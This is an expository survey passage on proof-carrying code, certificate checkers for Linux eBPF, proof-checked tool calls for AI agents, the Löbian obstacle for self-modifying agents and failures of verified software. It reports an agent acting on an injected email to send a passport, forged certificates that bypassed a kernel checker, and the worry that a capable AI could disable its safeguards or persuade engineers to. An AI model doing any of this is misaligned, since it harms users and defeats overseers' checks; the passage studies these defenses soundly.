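The proof checker in this system was about five pages of C code. The consumer also had to trust the procedure that computes the verification condition, which could let unsafe programs through if it omitted the condition for one kind of read. The consumer had to trust the axioms too. Necula admits to choosing the ones for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed. An axiom such as x + 1 > x is false for the largest number a machine can hold, and a producer could use the resulting contradiction to prove any program safe.

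Later designs changed what the consumer trusts, or made the proofs easier to produce:

- A certifying compiler, which Necula proposed as the next step, generates the proof while it translates the program. If the source language already guarantees that programs respect their data types, the compiler can carry this guarantee down to the machine code. The consumer need not trust the compiler, because a translation error that breaks the policy leaves the code without a valid proof.
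- Typed assembly language replaces the proof with notes on the type of data in each register, which a type checker compares with the code. The notes are easier to produce than a general proof, but they cover only what the type system can express, and the consumer has to trust that the type system is sound.
- Foundational proof-carrying code removes the procedure for verification conditions and the special axioms from the trusted base. The producer must prove safety directly from a logical description of the processor, including any typing rules the proof relies on. This leaves less to trust and more to prove.

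Other researchers kept the procedure but proved it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. In all these designs, the consumer still relies on the checker, the hardware, and a description of what the machine's instructions do.

### Linux without a supplied proof

Linux also lets users load small programs into its kernel, through a system called eBPF. The producer supplies no proof, so the eBPF verifier must analyse each program at loading time and establish that it uses memory safely and terminates. Any sound verifier for a general language must reject some safe programs, but the eBPF verifier also rejects some that are easy to prove safe.

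*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past byte 800. The verifier tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities are related. The second record's starting point and length can each be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes such rejections as a significant problem for developers.

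The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. Its faults have allowed malicious programs to pass the checks and then access any kernel memory or run an attacker's code, so most Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) reports that researchers have found several bugs in the part that computes ranges and have used formal methods to correct them. The paper's new method for tracking individual bits through multiplication became part of Linux 6.18. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning from a test version of Linux 6.19 that the verifier's bounds for a register had failed its own sanity check. The bounds can also become inconsistent on a path that no real run takes, so such a warning does not prove that there is a security hole.

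Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, bring back supplied proofs. If the verifier cannot show that a safety condition C holds on a path with condition P, it writes the formula "P and not C". A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that no values satisfy this formula, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof for the two records has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. With such proofs, the kernel can accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

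But BCF's proof checker is about five thousand lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically false. The checker also accepted the producer's conclusion for some steps without checking it, including one step in the 33-step proof. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. It rejects the forgeries and is 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Its trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula, so an error there could lead Keel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

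### A proof for each action

A certificate for a program covers everything the program will ever do. Such a certificate is hard to obtain for an AI agent because the agent's actions depend on the weights of a neural network. Several recent designs therefore certify only one action or output at a time.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this to agents that use tools. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent must attach a proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if it is valid. The agent has no other access to the outside world. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, just as the consumer in Necula and Lee's design recomputes the verification condition. Let C(s) mean that state s complies with the contract. Leaving aside changes while the Airlock checks the proof, the agent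 must show that

C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could produce from any compliant state s that fits what the agent can see.

The possible states come from a model of the tool. If the model allowed no states for some call, the statement would be vacuously true, so the agent must also prove that at least one state is possible.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, which is below the minimum. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and it tries to do so. The Airlock cannot recognise a malicious email,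 but it rejects this call too because the agent cannot prove that the address belongs to the consulate.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout for every agent, including a hostile one, if the tool models and the Airlock's software are correct. A developer could then replace the agent with a successor without proving anything about the successor's weights, as with the judge that Melo and colleagues place after a model. Unlike that judge, which must reach a verdict by itself, the Airlock only has to check a proof, so the contract can contain conditions that no program can decide. But the proof can only be about what the contract defines. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both parties choose in advance, so the proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7 but not that the hotel is good.

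Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a similar check with a different kind of proof. The method translates a policy into a polynomial that equals zero when an action complies and is positive otherwise. For example, a policy might require that a payment match the invoice and go to the right supplier. With account numbers a and b for the recipient and the supplier, this becomes

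(paid − invoiced)² + (a − b)² = 0.

Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that the equation holds, which can keep the invoice secret. Unlike a logical proof, a cryptographic proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and leaves a tiny chance that a false claim passes. Gabbay has not yet implemented the full scheme, and stresses that a certificate does not show that the policy was well chosen or translated without bugs.

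In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train the model itself to supply the proof. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a fixed verification program that it is correct. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. One possible proof consists of the numbers −1 and 1, because

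12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6.

Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the left side, and therefore 6. Since 6 itself divides both 12 and 18, it is their greatest common divisor. The verifier can confirm this with only a few multiplications and divisions.

A self-proving model gives a correct answer and proves it with high probability on a random input, so it may fail on some inputs. The verifier offers a stronger guarantee, because it protects its user against a wrong answer from any model on every input. A user who gets no valid proof can discard the answer. The method works only where somebody can write such a verifier, and nobody has a short calculation that confirms that an essay is honest. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers.

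### Proof that a program was run

Cryptographers can also prove that a given output came from a given program. This is useful when a company runs a model on its own computers and the customer cannot see which one. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes such a protocol for transformers. Both sides agree on a registered model, and the company then sends a proof with each output. If the registered model did not produce that output, the customer's verifier rejects the proof with high probability.

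This does not show whether the model is safe. For example, the owner of the version of `largest` that fails on lists beginning with one secret number could run it on such a list and provide a valid proof that the program, given this list, returned this wrong answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that most work on verifiable machine learning has proved that a computation took place rather than establishing properties of the model.

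Such a proof can, however, show that the system answering users' requests is the successor that the developer tested or verified. The evidence that this successor is safe still has to come from the earlier tests or from a certificate for the program.

### Finding the proof and writing the policy

Necula and Lee considered loop invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. A producer can sometimes avoid a hard proof by adding a run-time check. If it is difficult to show that i stays below n, the program can test this before each read and stop if the test fails, which makes the proof trivial. The checks slow the program, and stopping halfway may cause other problems.

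Proofs can also become exponentially longer than the program when the program contains long sequences of conditional branches. Necula and Lee had not run into this problem. They thought this might be because they wrote their programs by hand, and people find programs with such sequences hard to understand. An AI system that writes code may not have that reason to avoid them. But AI systems can now also write many formal proofs, and Ciliberto and colleagues count on this to make proofs for individual actions practical.

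Even with a better prover, someone must still write the policy. The policies used with proof-carrying code mostly concern memory, data types and termination, because these have precise definitions that apply to many programs. Necula and Lee's framework allows richer policies, such as a rule that a program must release a lock before it finishes. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable templates for common tasks such as payments and bookings, but accept that writing a contract that captures what the parties want is substantial work.

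Policies about memory do not constrain the values of an AI successor's weights. The verification condition for the summing loop does not include the values in the array, and a proof that software reads a network's weights safely would not depend on the values of those weights either.

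## Theorems about AI systems that must trust their successors

In proof-carrying code, one party supplies the program and another decides whether to run it. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would do both, rewriting its own code as soon as it had proved that the rewrite was useful. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed, in a draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an agent which demands such proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself. How much this matters for AI successors depends on what must be proved about them.

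### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) lists what comes with it:

- a utility function, which can be any formal measure of success, such as the total reward the machine expects to collect;
- axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting software and whatever its designers know about the environment, including probabilities;
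- a proof searcher, which generates pairs consisting of a program and a proof.

The axioms can describe the software that contains them, just as the program Q could refer to its own text when it searched for a proof of its own safety. In simplified form, the searcher looks for a program p and a proof that

expected utility of switching to p now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs p, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

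The right-hand side makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose one rewrite would raise the machine's utility by 10 but end the search, and another minute of searching would find a rewrite worth 20. Switching now is worse than continuing, so true axioms cannot yield a proof of the inequality, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem relies on this comparison. As he explains in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum, because before switching it must prove that looking for alternatives is not worthwhile.

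"Optimal" here means optimal according to the utility function and the axioms. If the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Axioms about the environment are even harder to get right. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argues that an agent has to assume prior probabilities for what it will observe and how reliable its memory is. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, he considers the agent's proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical calculations. The proof for `largest` needs no such assumptions, because it concerns only the program.

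The machine may also take too long to find a proof. Its searcher uses a version of Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all proof-generating programs in turn and gives the shorter ones more time. Under a typical weighting, a 100-bit program gets about 2^−100 of the running time. A program of that length that would take one second alone therefore finishes after about 4 × 10^22 years. The search is optimal only if one ignores constant factors like this one. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, if it can prove the benefit.

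He also claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. This doesn't follow if people accept axioms that it lacks, such as the consistency of the machine's own theory.

Another difficulty is that both sides of the inequality depend on rewrites that the machine or its successor will make after finding further proofs. To estimate how good those rewrites will be, the machine has to reason about whether the conclusions of its future proofs will be true.

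### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be the theory in which an agent reasons, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". An agent that relies on its own future proofs needs the principle □φ → φ, which means that φ is true if T proves it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this principle T can prove:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. This holds for any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T* be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. T* then proves that T has no proof of φ. T* also proves that adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves φ, so T* proves its own consistency.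 By Gödel's theorem T* is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

Now take an agent that performs an action only if T proves the action safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor's actions will be safe. It doesn't know what these actions will be. It does know the successor's rule, so it could complete the proof if it had

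□Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a.

By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves the action safe. For a dangerous action, such as driving into a wall, an agent reasoning in T would have to show that T contains no proof that the action is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing this would amount to proving that T is consistent. The agent therefore cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof in T that driving into the wall is safe, and do it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

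This limit differs from the one on certifying all safe programs, since the successor here may be an exact copy of an agent that people have every reason to trust. The agent can't adopt the missing principle as an axiom either. If a theory contained □φ → φ for every φ, with □ referring to the enlarged theory, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. The agent can work out in advance how the successor will act in every situation and prove each action safe, but this removes most of the reason for building a successor that can solve problems its predecessor cannot.

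The derivation uses only a few properties of proof, and many formal models give knowledge and belief similar properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions: an agent draws the consequences of what it knows, whenever it knows something it knows that it knows it, and it knows every theorem of the logic. Standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

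### Theories that approve other theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each theory Tₖ₊₁ add to Tₖ the principle that whatever Tₖ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, and so on down to T₀, where the chain ends after five successors. An agent whose theory contains every Tₖ can choose a successor at any finite level, such as T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but each later successor must be at a lower level, so the chain still ends. A system that modified itself once a second would use up a million levels in less than twelve days.

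The weaker theories would hardly limit ordinary software proofs, since the proof for `largest` works in T₀. The system only loses the ability to approve successors that rely on proofs.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions of an endless chain of agents. According to Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in these constructions can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level chosen at the start.

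One approach uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which includes the principle that whatever the next one proves is true. By itself, this principle would make the theories inconsistent. An escape clause can prevent this by ending the sequence at step n if one of the first n candidate proofs derives a contradiction from the standard axioms of set theory. Nobody expects to find such a contradiction, so in practice the sequence continues. If set theory is consistent, so are these theories, but each proves the false statement that set theory is inconsistent.

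An agent can tolerate this false theorem if it only needs to prove claims such as "this program never causes harm", because a consistent theory never proves a false claim of this type. If the theory proved that claim and the program did cause harm at step 1,000, the theory could also prove that the harm occurs, by working through the 1,000 steps, and would therefore be inconsistent.

Claims that something will happen eventually are riskier, because fully trusting successors' proofs of them could make an agent fail at its goal. Suppose the agents' goal is for one of them to press a button at some point. Today's agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or wait, and will wait only if it has a proof that someone will press it later. Today's agent accepts the successor's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that it can wait as well. Every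 agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

The other construction, which goes back to Benja Fallenstein, uses the same theory in every generation. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and, for each statement φ(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem does not make this theory inconsistent, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 instead of κ. The axioms require nothing when κ = 0, so they are true for that value. If they are true for some value of κ, then everything T proves is true for that value, which is what the axioms for the next value require. By induction, the axioms are true for every whole number κ.

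In a simplified version for safety, each agent acts only if it can prove that no harm will follow within κ steps. To approve a successor with the same rule, the agent considers two cases. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, building the successor takes one harmless step, after which the successor acts only if T proves that κ harmless steps will follow. By the axiom, κ − 1 harmless steps will in fact follow, which makes κ including the first. The proof does not depend on the value of κ, so it covers any number of steps, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way. This method, parametric polymorphism, works less well for goals like pressing a button eventually. When κ = 0, the axioms do not justify trusting the successor's proofs, so the agent cannot rely on those proofs to leave the button to its successor.

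Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in 2015 under the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write realistic characters much more intelligent than himself. They argued that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. They studied formal proofs because they considered them the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

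In the same year Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied some of this to HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They built a model of this logic inside the logic itself, which allowed the system to conclude φ from a proof that φ is provable. Since a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency, they had to assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set bigger than any that the usual axioms guarantee. Assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets let them extend the method to a form of parametric polymorphism for verifying systems that replace themselves. These assumptions are far stronger than most program proofs need.

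### Probability in place of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent could act on high probabilities instead. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Self-reference still causes trouble when a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but the system can avoid contradiction if its information about them is slightly imprecise. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a way to assign a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Consider the sentence G, "the probability of G is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what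 G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5, and the system can be uncertain whether P(G) is slightly below 0.5. Demski and colleagues note that this framework is not computationally feasible.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. The algorithm treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day it sets prices, which serve as probabilities, so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is self-trust, which means the algorithm can rely on its later conclusions without knowing what they will be. If it is asked today how likely a statement is, given that its own probability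 for that statement will be above 90% on a certain later date, its answer will in the long run be at least about 90%.

This property doesn't guarantee that the algorithm's answers will be good by any particular time. Demski and colleagues point out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property also concerns the same algorithm's later beliefs, while a developer has to judge the actions of a new program.

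Demski and colleagues study an agent's motives for changing itself. They call a property "tiling" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. Many agents fail this test, as a problem called counterfactual mugging illustrates. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth

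½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has already seen heads can only lose $10 by paying, so if it decides on the basis of what it has seen, it refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to turn itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this motive, because a UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it saw the coin.

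Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a UDT agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. A robot might, for example, rewire itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. They assume that the environment rewards behaviour and not the mechanism behind it, so rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and then choosing to press green. Pretending and then pressing green is worth no more than the best action today combined with the best choice tomorrow. If the robot expects to make the best choice tomorrow, it gains nothing by rewiring.

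The robot does not need to predict which button it will choose, so the theorem is compatible with the limit on predicting successors. But its estimate of how good its choice will be must be either correct or too high. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption is rather strong. They also assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. A successor with newly trained weights could respond differently to almost every observation. The theorem also allows modifications that the agent considers exactly as good as staying unchanged, and it would apply to an agent with a harmful utility function too.

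An informal research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the assumption that the agent knows how good a later choice will be. If the agent misjudges this by at most ε, no modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The note also argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that learns. Even if this is right, an agent with a small average error could still make one disastrous modification early on. Learning may not help with such modifications because, as Demski and colleagues observe, an agent never sees all the consequences of changing itself permanently.

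Work on smaller and larger versions of the problem continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts from a program that accepts provably safe successors, finds that it fails to prove itself safe, and restores its self-trust with a small change to the setup. Demski's current project, as MATS's *Abram Demski* describes it, uses two logical inductors, one for the scientific and philosophical progress of humans and one for that of AI, and asks when one should trust the other. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

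*What Comes with Cheap Math* describes a collaboration on trust between logical inductors in which Claude verifies the results in Lean. Its author had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems, so these statements might have gaps, as the first specification for `largest` did. In *Coherent Care*, Demski describes how hard it is to narrow many ideas down to an achievable next tiling theorem.

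### Trust certificates and object certificates

The agents in these theorems need what could be called a trust certificate, which establishes that whatever a successor proves is true, or that whatever it chooses is good. Proof-carrying code uses object certificates, which state a property of a particular program, such as that it never writes outside its memory. Löb's theorem does not rule out object certificates, because a proof about memory does not need the principle that whatever T proves is true.

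Object certificates are therefore enough when a checker outside the system installs each new version and requires a proof in T that the version never writes outside its own memory. Nobody has to prove that a version will choose good successors, since no version can install one. The checker does not have to prove that T is sound either, because the people who chose T take responsibility for that, as they do for the rest of the trusted base. For a property such as "never writes outside its memory", T only needs to be consistent, for the same reason that a consistent theory cannot falsely prove that a program never causes harm.

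Weaver finds that the problem becomes manageable under a similar arrangement, where the second agent is allowed to think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

If the checker is instead part of each version, a proof that the version keeps and obeys the checker is still an object certificate. People outside the system can then conclude that all later versions are safe, although the versions cannot prove this themselves. The obstacle returns when each version must itself prove that the proofs its successors rely on will have true conclusions.

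A self-improving system with a fixed checker can't adopt new axioms or a more efficient logic for its proofs, and people have to fix any bugs in the checker, as Cai and colleagues did for Linux by writing Keel. The proof that Keel is sound is a kind of trust certificate, since it covers every certificate that Keel accepts. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because its logic is stronger than the rules Keel applies. The proof corresponds to one step down the chain of theories, and a system that kept replacing its checker in this way would eventually run out of steps.

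The developers also lose the ability to delegate, because an object certificate covers only properties that somebody has defined. A trust certificate would let a system rely on its successor's judgment in situations nobody had foreseen.

Demski and colleagues want the broader assurance because a highly capable system might be motivated to remove its safeguards, by modifying itself or by manipulating people. A program that never writes outside its memory could still persuade an engineer to switch off the checker. They therefore look for designs in which the system has no such motive, and consider this a sensible precaution even for developers who think they have ruled out self-modification. They hope the same theory will help explain when people can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions, but accept that it is still far from giving significant practical advice.

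A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's account of this research agenda, agrees that the Löbian obstacle is important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, the commenter would prefer to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very capable. This assumption might make it easier to show that the system has desirable properties.

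The choice depends on how long the checker can stay fixed and on whether people can define the properties they care about. As long as people control which versions run, the Löbian obstacle is no reason to reject object certificates. But a system that redesigned its own checker, or built successors on computers outside its developers' control, would need something closer to a trust certificate. None of the theorems above provides one for a trained neural network.

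## The record of verified software in use

Verified programs have now been in use long enough to show how they fail. The best-known cases are an operating-system kernel, a compiler, a few distributed systems and part of a processor. For each, we can ask whether a fault appeared despite the proof, and whether it was in the verified part, the specification or the trusted base.

### The seL4 kernel

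seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it performs only the most basic tasks of an operating system, such as sharing out memory and passing messages between programs. The research group Trustworthy Systems gives the kernel's size at the time of the first proof as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and took up 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. By the time of Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

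The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel. An abstract specification states what each system call does, a more detailed one states how, and the C code implements it. Klein and colleagues proved that each description allows everything that the next one down can do. A property that holds for every behaviour in the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code too. They used the abstract specification to prove that no application can change data without authorisation. This took seven person-months, and they estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long. An automatic tool later extended the proof from the C code to the machine code, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

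Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving the C code correct took 20.5, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries. The security proofs took another 4.1. Klein and colleagues expect that a team with these tools could write and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, about twice the estimated effort of writing one in the ordinary way.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The first 16 were found through only light use, though, and a thorough test campaign would have found more.

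The theorems still assume that the hand-written assembly code, the 1,200 lines of boot code, the cache management and the hardware are correct. One development board violated the hardware assumption by sending interrupts that the kernel had switched off. The formal model rules this out, so a programmer who trusted it would have deleted the code that handles such interrupts.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, in testing or in use. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but anyone can inspect the code and publish a counterexample. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every change to exercise the unverified parts and check that the specification describes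 what they meant.

For a system that keeps changing, the cost of repeating the proof matters more than the cost of the first one. Klein and colleagues recorded several cases:

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Cost of verifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | A day's work | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
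| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months of work | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The permission to reply took a lot of work to verify because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Klein and colleagues had proved more than 150 invariants, and every operation has to preserve them. If an AI system rewrote such a kernel, a small edit could therefore require a great deal of new proof.

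### Six CPU-years of random programs

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, written by Xavier Leroy and colleagues and verified in the proof assistant Rocq. The proof establishes that if CompCert produces machine code for any source program, the code behaves in a way that the program allows. The best independent test of this claim came from Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith's developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for differing outputs, since at most one could be right. They reported 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

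They found wrong answers from CompCert too. One came from this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The function should always return 1, because the expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1 and −1 is smaller than both. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, and −1 becomes the largest possible value when treated as unsigned. The fault was in the unverified front end, which translated the C text into the form that the proof started from. The front end had five other faults of this kind, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover part of the front end.

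Another problem was in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The model set no limit on this number because the developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject values out of range, which it did.

Csmith found no bugs in the optimising middle part of CompCert, though it found some there in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, it could find no wrong-code errors in the development version. Later tests did expose cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. In a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had worked on CompCert wrote that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" of this kind after 64-bit integers were added. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which applies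 only when the compiler produces code, but users who need their program compiled would still call them bugs.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that have to agree on their data even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These were research prototypes with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof each. The bugs fell into three layers:

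| Layer | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted every program if the prover crashed |

Most faults in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a client could hide a second request inside the name of the data it asked for, and other requests then returned wrong values.

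IronFleet's code discarded repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. A client that asked this system once to add 1 to a counter could find that the server had added 2. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left repeated requests to the application. Both sides thought that "linearizable", the technical term for the guarantee, had a clear meaning, but they disagreed about whether it covered repeated requests.

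The fault in the build tool was the most dangerous for anyone who relies on certificates. The verifier reported its results in one message and a crash of the prover in another, and the build tool read only the first. When the prover crashed, even a program that asserted a falsehood would pass. All the critical faults in the verification tools lay outside the core that does the reasoning. By contrast, the Linux certificate checker that Cai and colleagues examined had incorrect rules in the core itself.

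Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. In four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 reported in one year. This supports the case for proving protocols correct, but doing so would have prevented only about 2% of the reported bugs. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, many of which the prototypes did not have. The study reported no faults in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, but it did not look for any there, so this is not evidence that those layers were sound.

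### Attacks that the models left out

seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through cache timing, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, because its model does not include cache timing. Two programs that share a processor usually share its cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. If one program's memory accesses depend on a secret key, they push the other program's data out of particular places in the cache. The other program can then time its own accesses, see which have become slow and work out parts of the key.

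Meltdown and Spectre, attacks published in 2018, exploit the way processors execute instructions before confirming that they should run. In Meltdown, a program tries to read memory it has no right to read. The processor may fetch the secret value and start using it before the access check takes effect. It then discards the results, as its specification requires. But if the program has used the secret to choose which table entry to load, that entry stays in the cache, and the program can identify it by timing its reads and so learn the secret.

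Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, point out that functional correctness in the classic sense does not forbid leaks in which the secret never appears in an official result. For the part of an Intel processor that carries out calculations, they therefore also required that the result of each operation depend only on that operation's own inputs. A proof of correctness already guarantees this if the specification fixes the result for every input, but the specification leaves the results of some operations undefined in rare cases. To save power, modern circuits often leave old data in place until the next operation needs the space, so an undefined result could contain data from an earlier operation. Bar Kama and Kaivola found several such leaks, all of which the specification had permitted.

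The US defence research agency DARPA commissioned attacks on verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a red team of professional hackers could easily take over the vehicles. Engineers then rebuilt the critical software, using seL4 to separate the flight controls from less trusted software such as the camera's. In a 2015 trial, the red team had six weeks with the helicopter's software and began with control of one part of the system, but could not get from there to the flight controls.

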